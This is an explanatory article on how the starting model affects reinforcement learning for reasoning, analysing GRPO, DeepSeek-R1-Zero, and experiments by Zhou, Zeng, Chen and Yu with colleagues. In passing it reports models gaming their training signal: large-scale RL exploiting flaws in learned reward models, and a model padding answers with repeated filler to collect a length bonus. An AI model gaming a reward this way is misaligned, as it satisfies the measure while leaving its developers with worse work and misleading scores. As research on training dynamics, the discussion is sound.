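# Does reinforcement learning from an instruction-tuned model produce superficial reasoning?

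## Base models, instruction-tuned models and reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call the written reasoning a trace, or a chain of thought. It often contains what look like plans, checks and second thoughts, and researchers disagree about how much these help the model reach its answer.

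Part of the disagreement is about the model that RL starts from. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, March 2025) reported that RL on an instruction-tuned model produced "superficial reasoning", whereas RL on the untuned version produced self-reflection and longer traces. To judge that claim, readers need to know how the two kinds of model differ and what the RL rewards. They also need to decide what "superficial" means, because people have used the word for at least five different faults.

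### From base model to instruct model

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions of the same kind, since both are plausible continuations. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran RL on ten base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and found that early in training, such models often continued into irrelevant text instead of stopping.

Further training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, or instruct model, which treats the text it receives as a request. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually complete recipe for this, starting from the Llama 3.1 base models. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to prompts token by token. The second is preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability towards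 the better one. The last is RL on checkable answers, which Lambert and colleagues named "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 63.4% on MATH (a set of competition problems) after SFT, 59.9% after preference tuning and 67.3% after RL. So a model released as "instruct" may already have had the kind of RL that a later experiment sets out to apply to it.

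Older training methods also ended in RL, but their rewards were based on human preferences. As Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, people ranked a model's responses, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and RL trained the first model to produce responses that the second scored highly. RL on checkable answers replaces the second model with a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the submitted code against tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences or opinion of the reasoning.

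The line between base and instruct models is less clean in practice than in the definitions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI and its partners released with all the training data. The base model's training has three stages, and the middle one deliberately includes instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later fine-tuning, so by the strict definition Olmo 3 Base is not quite a base model. Olmo 3 Instruct, which later training taught to answer without a long trace, started not from the base model but from a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT on long traces. The developers chose this checkpoint because it raised the average score of an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version from 44.5 to 47.8 over ten benchmarks.

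### Four starting points that share a name

Papers on RL often describe the starting model only as "SFT". *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), for example, describes RL on checkable answers as typically beginning from "an SFT checkpoint", a phrase that doesn't specify what the fine-tuning data contained. Zhou and colleagues use the label both for a general-purpose instruct model and for a base model fine-tuned on one dataset of spatial questions. Across the literature, RL begins from at least four kinds of model.

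| Starting point | Training after the base stage | Typical answer before RL | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | Uneven; may ignore the requested format or fail to stop | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| General instruct model | Requests of all kinds with good responses, usually preferences, sometimes RL | Tidy and fairly short | Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct |
| Model fine-tuned on short worked solutions | Mathematics problems with a few steps leading straight to the answer | A few steps, little rechecking | Mistral-Small-24B after SFT on about 15,000 short solutions |
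| Model fine-tuned on long traces | Long reasoning with checks and changes of approach, usually from a stronger model | Often thousands of tokens, with rechecking | DeepSeek-V3-Base after the "cold start" for DeepSeek-R1 |

Zeng and colleagues are among the few who distinguish between these. They ran one experiment with short worked solutions and another with a general instruction dataset, and they state that neither kind of response came from a long-trace model. By contrast, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI collected several thousand long traces to start training its reasoning model R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Its researchers sampled these from an earlier model, kept the ones with correct answers and a readable format, and used human annotators and another model to rewrite them in a conversational first person. The mathematical examples in the larger set they used for later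 fine-tuning average about 6,100 tokens.

The distinction matters because the usual argument against SFT applies to only some of these starting points. DeepSeek-AI argued that human-written solutions tend to leave out reflection and verification, so a model trained to reproduce those solutions learns to omit these steps too. That is a reasonable concern about short worked solutions, and perhaps about general instruction data, but it doesn't obviously apply to long traces, which contain a lot of reflection. The concern with long traces is instead that the model learns to produce reflection as a style.

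### How the reward reaches the trace

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper variant of an older method, PPO. PPO needs a second network to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO dispenses with that network and compares each response with its siblings. For every question the model samples a group of $G$ responses, each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes an "advantage":

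$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples eight responses to a problem, two of them are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25, and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

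Training then applies that single number to every token in the response. A positive advantage makes each token more likely in its context and a negative one makes it less likely, while a clipping rule keeps any one update small. Rare successes get more weight. If one response out of eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, but if seven were correct, each would get only +0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that, as a side effect, questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong produce the largest advantages in magnitude. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no training signal.

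The formula does not include the quality of the trace. If one of the two correct responses is a single line followed by the answer, and the other is a page of careful work that tries an inadequate method and then switches to a better one, both receive +1.73. A page of good work that ends in an arithmetic error receives −0.58, the same as a wrong guess. (The original version of GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, which introduces a length bias.)

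This scheme favours careful work only if it is right more often. Another group of eight might contain four long traces, three of them correct, and four short ones, one of them correct. Half the answers are right, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The long traces average +0.5 and the short ones −0.5, so over many such questions the model will drift towards longer traces. If the short traces were right just as often, the reward would not favour the long ones. The reward therefore doesn't push a model that can already answer a class of questions in one line to answer them any other way.

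Rewarding the steps would change this. *DeepSeekMath* did so with a model trained to score each step, and in its experiments this worked better than rewarding the outcome alone. But DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models in the reasoning training for *DeepSeek-R1*, because it had seen that large-scale RL tends to exploit their flaws. Rewarding the final answer has remained common. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with the same 1-or-0 reward.

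The starting model matters in two ways. First, it determines which responses are sampled, and RL of this kind can only reinforce what the current model writes. If all eight responses are one-liners, GRPO will reinforce the correct one-liners. A base model's responses usually vary more, though much of that variety is useless. An instruct model's responses are cleaner but may resemble one another more closely. How much this matters is an empirical question and depends on what the instruct model's fine-tuning data contained.

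The second way is a penalty, used in most versions of GRPO, for moving too far from a reference model, which is normally the starting model at first. *DeepSeekMath* started from an instruct model and gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. DeepSeek-AI's later run from a base model used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which left much more room to drift. Two experiments that both report "GRPO from an instruct model" may therefore differ greatly in how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

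### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

That later run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI announced in January 2025 alongside R1. The researchers applied RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without any SFT. This procedure is now known as zero-RL. They sampled 16 responses per question. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags, regardless of its content.

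Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem, though the training did not reward length. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces a now-famous trace from partway through training, in which the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. After squaring both sides and rearranging, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and returns to the start of the problem. The paper presents this "aha moment" as a sign that the model had taught itself to rethink. As support, it reports that a set of reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent over the run.

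Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They attribute a jump in response length and accuracy to that change, which may also have contributed to the spike in "wait". They also acknowledge that, before reinforcement learning, the base model had already been trained on text containing a significant amount of reasoning, including answers that OpenAI's models had written and other people had posted on the web.

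The starting model became an issue because of DeepSeek-AI's reason for skipping SFT. The researchers hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might limit what a model explores, and that RL without them would be better at bringing out new ones. R1-Zero's success is consistent with that hypothesis, but testing it would require the same RL starting from the instruct version of DeepSeek-V3, which is not among the training stages the paper compares. Other groups made the comparison with much smaller models.

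### Five senses of "superficial"

Those groups have since called traces superficial, trivial, fake or decorative, often using the words interchangeably. But the words describe different faults, and each fault needs its own kind of evidence.

- A trace is *generic* if it would fit any question of its type. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the question is whether a box or a desk is closer to the camera. The trace announces a plan to measure the distance to each object, and the answer follows with no measuring in between. Reading the trace beside a different question is enough to show the fault.
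- A trace is *imitative* if the model has picked up the form of someone else's reasoning without the function that the form served. This is a claim about where the trace came from, so the text alone cannot settle it. DeepSeek-AI gives some grounds for taking the possibility seriously: *DeepSeek-R1* warns that R1's vivid first-person manner mainly reflects the developers' own design choices and may win more trust from users than it deserves.
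- A trace is *ineffective* if its rechecking does not help. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that R1 often goes back over formulations of a problem that it has already examined, which they call rumination. Showing that the rechecking is useless takes more than spotting the repetition. One has to compare the answers before and after it.
- A trace is *decorative* if the answer does not depend on it. The evidence here has to come from intervention: delete or corrupt a step and see whether the answer changes.
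- A trace is *invalid* if it reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning, or by a method that breaks down when the problem changes. Someone has to check the steps, or try the model on new problems.

An invented example shows how a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Asked for the area of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 6, the model writes: "The area is the total of the sides. 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18. Wait, let me recheck. 9 + 9 = 18. The answer is 18." The model calculated the perimeter, but the answer is correct because this rectangle's area and perimeter happen to be the same number.

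The reasoning is invalid, and the rechecking is ineffective because it covers the addition but not the mistaken method. The trace is not generic, however, because it calculates with the numbers in the question. It may not be decorative either. If the model gets its 18 from that sum, changing one of the 3s in the trace will change the answer. Whether the trace is imitative depends on where the model picked up "Wait, let me recheck", which the trace does not show. The box-and-desk trace, by contrast, is entirely generic and may well be decorative, but it contains no rechecking and no false step.

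GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward would give the rectangle trace the same reward as a correct derivation. A count of reflective words would score the trace as reflective, and a measure that counts rechecking as failed only when the final answer is wrong would not flag it. For a rectangle with sides 4 and 6, however, the same method gives 20, while the area is 24.

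## The case that starting from an instruction-tuned model makes reasoning trivial

The argument against starting RL from an instruction-tuned model is that RL can reinforce only what the model already writes. Instruction tuning trains the model to write short, tidy responses in which it rarely checks its work or changes method, so RL has few instances of either to reinforce. On this view, accuracy rises because the model gets better at producing answers, while the text before the answer remains superficial. A good benchmark score doesn't answer this objection, because the objection is about how the model reaches its answers.

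Zhou and colleagues came to this view after trying to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero in a model that handles images. Their experiment is weaker evidence than their wording suggests. A better-controlled experiment by Zeng and colleagues, on text alone, supports the view more firmly.

### Qwen2-VL-2B with and without instruction tuning

Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train both the base and instruct versions of Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters. Its vision encoder converts an image into vectors, which its language model takes in along with the question. The training data came from SAT, a dataset of 218,000 question-answer pairs about scenes generated by a physics engine. They used the static part of SAT, which asks about the relative position, depth and number of objects.

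The model sampled eight responses per question. A response earned one point for a correct final answer and another for putting its thinking and answer inside the required tags, whatever the thinking contained. The researchers trained the base model for 1,500 steps and set the cap on each response as high as 700 tokens because they found that responses would not grow under a lower cap. They ended the base model's prompt with "Let me solve this step by step" and an opening thinking tag, so every response began as if a worked solution were already under way.

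At first the base model's responses got shorter, as RL soon stopped it from producing HTML code. The responses then lengthened steadily while accuracy rose. In one response, the model concludes that a bed is not above a doorway, then continues, "But wait! I can think of something else." The researchers present this as the visual counterpart of R1-Zero's "aha moment".

The instruct model's responses, by contrast, shortened sharply early in training and stayed short. Zhou and colleagues give the box-and-desk trace as their example of what the responses became.

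They looked for the cause by freezing parts of the model so that RL could not change them. One possibility was that RL was improving the model's visual perception and not its reasoning. If so, freezing the language model should preserve the gains, and freezing the vision encoder should force the model to improve by reasoning instead. Neither expectation fitted the results very well. Both frozen versions scored higher than the version in which everything could change, and both still gave short, trivial responses. The responses shrank even with the language model frozen, when RL could not change the part that writes the trace, so the instruct model could apparently already produce short, generic traces before RL began.

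The researchers also tried rewarding longer responses with a bonus of 0.001 per token, so 1,000 tokens added as much reward as a correct answer. Responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, the model listed positions the giraffe was not in (not directly above, not directly below, not in front) and repeated them until it reached the length limit.

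The way GRPO normalizes rewards helps explain why such a small bonus had such a large effect. Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct and properly tagged, four of them 100 tokens long and four 200. Without the bonus, every reward is 2 and the question provides no training signal. With it, the rewards are 2.1 and 2.2, the mean is 2.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The long responses therefore get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, the same as right and wrong answers get in a group that splits evenly. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a slight difference in reward when it is the only one in the group. So the failed length reward shows that responses can get longer without better reasoning, but it is little evidence about instruct models in particular. Zhou and colleagues did not try the same bonus on the base model, which might have padded its responses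 just as readily.

### The "trivial" models scored higher

On CV-Bench, a test of 2,638 questions about real images, the models scored as follows.

| Starting model | Further training on SAT | CV-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 31.38% |
| Base | SFT | 57.84% |
| Base | RL | 59.47% |
| Instruct | None | 55.64% |
| Instruct | RL, nothing frozen | 63.57% |
| Instruct | RL, language model frozen | 65.35% |
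| Instruct | RL, vision encoder frozen | 68.34% |
| Instruct | RL, a run from the comparison of prompts | 66.03% |

Zhou and colleagues stress that RL lifted the base model by almost 30 points, to 59.47%, and past the instruct model. But that comparison uses the instruct model as released. After RL, every version of the instruct model beat the RL-trained base model by at least four points. They also report that the instruct model did better when the prompt asked for only the answer than when it also asked for reasoning.

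A defender of the view can accept all this, because the claim was that the instruct model improved "despite" its reasoning. If dropping the trace raises the score, the trace was doing nothing useful. But the result also counts against the view, because a model that writes out its reasoning scores 59% and one that writes hardly any scores in the sixties, so a lack of written reasoning is not what holds models back on these questions. Spatial questions of this kind may be a bad place to look for the benefits of thinking in words. If so, they are also a bad place to show that a model loses something by not doing it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, followed the same set-up with the same instruct model and got 76.76% without written thinking against 70.36% with it. They attribute the trivial traces to the limited ability of small models.

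The scores by question type make the contrast between reasoning and guessing look even weaker. CV-Bench's depth and distance questions each offer two objects to choose from, so guessing would score about 50%. After RL, the base model scored 54.16% on depth and 56.66% on distance. On depth questions, which include the box-and-desk question, it therefore did little better than chance despite its longer and more reflective traces, while the three instruct versions in the freezing experiment scored between 61.5% and 65.7%.

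Most of the base model's improvement probably also came from learning to answer in a form the grader accepts. Before RL it scored 31.66% on distance, well below chance, and 0% on VSR, a test that asks whether a statement about an image is true or false. A model that guessed in an accepted form would get about half of such questions right, so scores this low mean that much of the output (the HTML, for example) did not count as an answer. SFT on the same data raised the base model to 57.84% on CV-Bench, 1.6 points below RL, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. RL's much larger lead over SFT on VSR, 62.32% against 35.80%, is hard to interpret because the SFT model was also below chance there.

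None of these numbers measures reasoning. Zhou and colleagues support the word "trivial" with an example and a set of length curves, but they don't report what share of either model's traces were generic. The bed-and-doorway trace breaks off just after "But wait!", so readers can't see whether the second thought improved on the first. Their table of earlier attempts also contains a counterexample. Of the three projects it lists that applied RL to Qwen2-VL instruct models, two had shrinking responses and no "aha moment", but the third, R1-Multimodal-Journey, did have one.

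The response lengths may also have diverged because of the training formula rather than the quality of the models' reasoning. Zhou and colleagues used the original form of GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong response of 400 tokens is therefore penalized half as much as each token in a wrong response of 200 tokens, which favors long wrong answers. Each token in a correct response is reinforced more when the response is short, which favors short correct answers. The first effect matters more for a model that starts out mostly wrong, as the base model did, and the second matters more for a model that is already right more than half the time. It is unclear how much of the divergence this explains, but using the corrected formula would have removed the doubt.

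The researchers called their report a work in progress and noted that their failures did not show instruct models to be incapable of effective visual reasoning. The experiment does establish that RL on one small instruct model, with one dataset, produced better answers and shorter traces. Calling that "superficial reasoning" in contrast to the base model's "genuine problem-solving strategies" requires evidence that the base model used its longer traces to solve problems. The near-chance scores on depth and distance provide little such evidence.

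### Fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B before RL

Zeng and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties. An off-the-shelf instruct model differs from its base model in many ways, so they took a single base model, Mistral-Small-24B, and varied only the amount of SFT before RL. They fine-tuned it on about 15,000 short worked solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH, saved the model after 100 and 500 steps, and then ran RL from both checkpoints and from the base model. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. They also removed the division by length from GRPO.

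The SFT checkpoints were considerably more accurate than the base model when RL began, but the base model overtook them and finished with higher accuracy and longer responses. The 500-step checkpoint finished further behind the base model than the 100-step one.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the models' responses to competition problems from OlympiadBench and mark four behaviours: backtracking (giving up an approach after finding an error), verification (checking an intermediate result), setting subgoals, and enumeration (working through the possible cases). They preferred this to counting words like "wait", which turned out to be a poor guide to these behaviours. In another of their runs, such words stayed rare throughout training while GPT-4o found more and more verification, much of it unannounced recalculation.

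When RL started from the base model, verification and backtracking rose from almost zero to about half of all responses. With 100 steps of SFT first, enumeration, verification and backtracking all levelled off at lower rates. With 500 steps, enumeration and verification declined markedly late in training. So in this model at least, a moderate amount of SFT on short solutions made RL less likely to produce the behaviour people usually call reasoning.

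The base model's checks were also sometimes useful. In one trace, the trained base model substitutes its first solution into the original expression, finds that it doesn't satisfy the conditions, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. This is a single example, but reconsidering changes the outcome here, unlike in the bed-and-doorway trace.

The SFT solutions and the RL problems came from the same two collections, so a model that has already studied the solutions may get every sampled answer right. RL would then stall for lack of informative questions rather than for lack of variety in the reasoning. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the researchers got the same pattern when they repeated the procedure with OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset. The table gives the best result each model reached within 100 iterations of RL.

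| SFT steps before RL | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 36.6 | 45.0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 30.7 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 23.3 | 26.9 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 20.7 | 18.1 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 34.0 |

Just 20 steps, or roughly 10,000 examples at 512 per step, already lower the average score by five points. After 1,000 steps the average is about 34, compared with 27.6 for the base model with no further training, so most of the gain RL would otherwise have produced is lost.

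The losses were also larger on harder problems. Even 4,000 steps of SFT lowered the score by only about four points on GSM8K, where a few lines of arithmetic normally suffice, but by nearly 19 on MATH500 and about 19 and 23 on the two competition sets in the table. This pattern could mean that SFT left the model able to write short solutions and little else, or just that it made the model somewhat worse at mathematics, which would show first on hard problems. The experiment with short worked solutions counts against the second explanation, because there SFT made the model better at mathematics before RL, yet the model still ended up behind after RL.

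This is the best evidence for the view, but it comes from one base model and two kinds of SFT data, neither of which contained long traces. Published instruct models have usually been through more than SFT, and their developers chose the data with far more care than fine-tuning on a generic dataset at a constant learning rate involves. The runs were also limited to 100 iterations, so the fine-tuned models might have caught up eventually. Starting from a base model doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. When Zeng and colleagues applied RL to the older Mistral-7B, its responses got longer by filling up with incoherent text in several languages.

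### How fine-tuning could narrow what RL works with

Zeng and colleagues suggest that SFT restricts exploration, which in RL means trying out responses other than those the model currently favours. The idea is simple enough to follow through the arithmetic. SFT adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the demonstration, which is the response the model should copy, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives that token after the preceding ones. Reducing $L$ means raising the probability of the demonstrated tokens. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, this lowers the total probability of the alternatives, which include both unhelpful continuations and good ones that the demonstration's writer happened not to use.

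In a hypothetical example, a base model that has just worked out a result goes straight to the final answer 90% of the time, checks the result 5% of the time and tries a second method 5% of the time. Fine-tuning it on thousands of solutions that all go straight to the answer then cuts the rate of checking to 0.1%.

If GRPO samples eight responses per question, the chance that at least one response in the group contains a check is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%, for the base model and $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, for the fine-tuned model. The response with the check must also earn a higher reward than the other responses in its group, which happens only on questions where checking makes a difference. The base model has many such opportunities. Each time checking is rewarded, it becomes a little more common, so it appears in more groups and has more chances to be rewarded. This process can produce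 a rise from almost nothing to half of all responses, like the one in Mistral-Small-24B.

In the fine-tuned model the same process starts about forty times slower, and in the meantime short solutions are rewarded whenever they are correct. Each reward makes them more likely and everything else less likely. Checking remains possible because its probability never falls to zero. The mechanism therefore predicts that an instruct model will develop new behaviour slowly, perhaps too slowly for it to appear during a typical experiment.

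This argument also applies to Zhou and colleagues' results with little adjustment. A response with one generic sentence inside the thinking tags already earns the full point for format. On a question with two options, it also earns the point for correctness at least half the time by luck, and more often if the model can get the answer without reasoning. If an instruct model reliably writes such responses, it isn't obvious how training would lead it to write longer ones. The penalty for moving away from the starting model may also have kept responses short, since Zhou and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.04, forty times the weight in the Mistral-Small-24B runs.

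Some of the evidence on sampling fits well. When Zeng and colleagues raised the number of responses per question from 8 to 32 for Mistral-Small-24B, accuracy after 100 steps was about six points higher, and with only one or four responses training became unstable. In a much smaller model, sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, generally gave better results than sampling at a lower one. Both changes increase the chance that a rare but useful response gets into the group. (More responses also make the estimate of the average reward steadier, so the first result has another possible explanation.)

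In a blog post, the researcher Shreyas Sharma describes running GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a list of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. After 256 steps, the model produced almost no reasoning and its responses had not grown longer. Zhou and colleagues had the same complaint, but Sharma's model was text-only and his task was one where trying out combinations plainly helps. Sharma also reports that including a well-chosen worked example in the prompt during RL could double the reward and change the mix of reasoning behaviours. If so, the instruct model could still search for a solution but rarely did so without prompting. This is consistent with a narrowed distribution that a small change to the prompt was enough to widen.

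### Does entropy bear this out?

A direct test would measure how varied a model's responses are before RL and see whether that predicts what RL achieves. The usual measure is entropy, which *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a key diagnostic for the diversity of a model's output. For one choice among several continuations with probabilities $p_i$, it is

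$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one continuation is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In the invented case, the base model's choice between answering, checking and trying another method has an entropy of about 0.39 (using natural logarithms). If fine-tuning cuts the probabilities of checking and trying another method to 0.1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.016.

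The first complication is that RL also reduces the variety of a model's output. *SRFT* (2025), which proposes a way to combine SFT and RL in a single stage, reports that training on a model's own samples makes entropy fall rapidly as the output becomes more deterministic. This happens because, with a reward of +1 for correct responses and −1 for incorrect ones, the RL objective separates into two parts, and the part for correct responses raises their likelihood in much the same way as SFT raises the likelihood of a demonstration, except that the model wrote these responses itself. The contrast between a base model that explores and an instruct model that doesn't is therefore too sharp, since the base model starts with more variety but loses it as training proceeds.

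A model can lose variety in its responses without solving fewer problems. Zeng and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, for Mistral-Small-24B. If RL from the base model had only taught it to pick its best existing solution more often, the base model should have caught up given enough attempts, but it was still at least 13 points behind with k as high as 128. The researchers conclude that RL improved the model's reasoning and did not just reorder its responses. They don't report pass@k for the checkpoints that went through SFT before RL. Those figures would test the narrowing account more directly than accuracy or length can.

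What a model learns during SFT can still affect its variety after RL. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. During SFT, one agent learned to reproduce only the commands, and another learned to reproduce the computer's output as well. After the same GRPO training, the first had an entropy of 0.716 and the second 0.779. Both had been through SFT, so this doesn't compare a fine-tuned model with a base model.

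But the same experiments cast doubt on entropy as a measure of useful exploration. The agent trained with ECHO, a variant of GRPO, had the highest entropy but solved fewer tasks in 16 attempts than the agent with an entropy of 0.779. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics and concluded that higher entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are both methods for controlling the loss of entropy. Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest entropy and some of the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but did not match the best accuracy.

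This makes sense because entropy doesn't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. A model that gives equal probability to "so", "thus" and "hence" has an entropy of about 1.1 at that point, nearly three times that of the base model in the invented case, but it is not exploring anything. Entropy adds together uncertainty about how to phrase a step, uncertainty between a good method and a bad one, and uncertainty between two good methods. Only the last is worth keeping, so SFT does no harm if it mostly removes the other two. A fall in entropy afterwards doesn't show which kind SFT removed.

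The narrowing account therefore counts against fine-tuning on short solutions, but not against SFT in general, since demonstrations full of checks should give RL more checks to reinforce. Zhou and colleagues have since moved in this direction. *VisualThinker*, a later version of their report on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, still describes the traces from RL on instruct models as trivial, and now also as lacking in diversity. But the best reported score on CV-Bench rose from 59.47%, with RL and no SFT, to 70.58%, after the researchers added a small amount of cold-start data.

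## Whether copying another model's reasoning before RL teaches only its form

If short demonstrations leave RL with few checks to reinforce, one remedy is to fine-tune first on long traces that contain many. These traces usually come from a stronger model, and researchers call training on them distillation, or a cold start when RL follows. Two papers disagree about whether this helps. *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, April 2025) reported that vision-language models trained this way learned to sound like the stronger model but scored lower than before, and that after RL they performed worse than models that had skipped the copying. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, December 2025) found that copying helped models from the same families.

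### Traces from a model that could not see

Chen and colleagues wanted their models to reason like DeepSeek-R1, which cannot take in images. They therefore had one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models describe each image in detail, and gave R1 the description along with the question. They prompted R1 to answer as if it were looking at the image. Another OpenAI model then edited R1's reasoning traces, changing phrases such as "the description says" to "the image shows". The researchers kept only the traces that ended in a correct answer.

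One of their published examples shows the weakness of this procedure. The question is how many objects remain in a scene after all the balls are gone. R1 counts one sphere and three cylinders, then writes, "Wait, but I should make sure there are no other balls mentioned." This check is sensible for R1, which can reread the text description of the scene. A student model that learns to write the same sentence is given the image instead, so it would have to look at the image again, and the trace contains no example of doing that.

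The researchers then searched the traces for eight words and phrases, including "wait", "check" and "mistake". They meant to exclude every trace containing one from the 126,413 in the SFT set, because they thought reflective traces might be too complex to imitate. They put some of the questions that had led R1 to use these phrases into the RL set instead. So the main experiments left out most of R1's explicit rechecking. To see what happens when a model copies it, they also assembled 55,000 traces that all contained one of the phrases.

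The researchers call what the students wrote after SFT "pseudo reasoning paths". These traces resemble those of a model trained by RL but contain "prolonged, hesitant, less informative steps, and incorrect reasoning". The researchers give an example but don't report how common such traces were. Most of their evidence consists of scores, such as these averages over six tests of visual mathematics and logic.

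| SFT data for Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 25,000 traces without reflective markers | 21.6 |
| 55,000 traces with reflective markers | 21.3 |
| 126,000 traces without reflective markers | 12.7 |

Larger models fared no better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost about half its score after SFT on the full set.

RL did not repair the damage from SFT. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct averaged 28.8 as released and 32.5 after GRPO alone, but only 19.8 when SFT on 25,000 traces came before GRPO. SFT before GRPO also hurt the base version, though less. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, even 5,000 traces hurt performance. The fine-tuned 3B models began RL with a higher reward than the model that had skipped SFT. The one trained on 10,000 traces started at about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the model without SFT. The model without SFT soon overtook them and finished at about 0.5 against 0.35, with shorter responses.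 Zeng and colleagues had seen the same early lead and later stall in Mistral-Small-24B, but after SFT on short solutions.

These results show that copying R1 did harm. They are weaker evidence that it taught the form of reasoning without the function, because a model can lose accuracy for other reasons, such as running out of tokens before it answers. They also suggest that the copied reflective markers were not the main problem. Training on traces full of these markers lowered the average to 21.3, and training on a smaller set without any lowered it to 21.6. More SFT generally did more harm, so the larger set might have lowered the average slightly more even without the markers.

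### The opposite result from the same models

Yu and colleagues drew their SFT and RL questions from the same thirteen datasets. The traces came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, vision-language models that took the images themselves as input. The traces were selected by rejection sampling, which keeps only sampled responses with correct answers. The table gives averages over four visual mathematics tests.

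| Starting model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | SFT then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

SFT improved every model, and SFT followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone every time. SFT on 2,000 copied traces raised accuracy about as much as GRPO on 20,000 questions. But this SFT cold start helped the strongest model least, adding one point. The benefit disappeared with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with DAPO scored 56.0 without a cold start and 55.9 with one.

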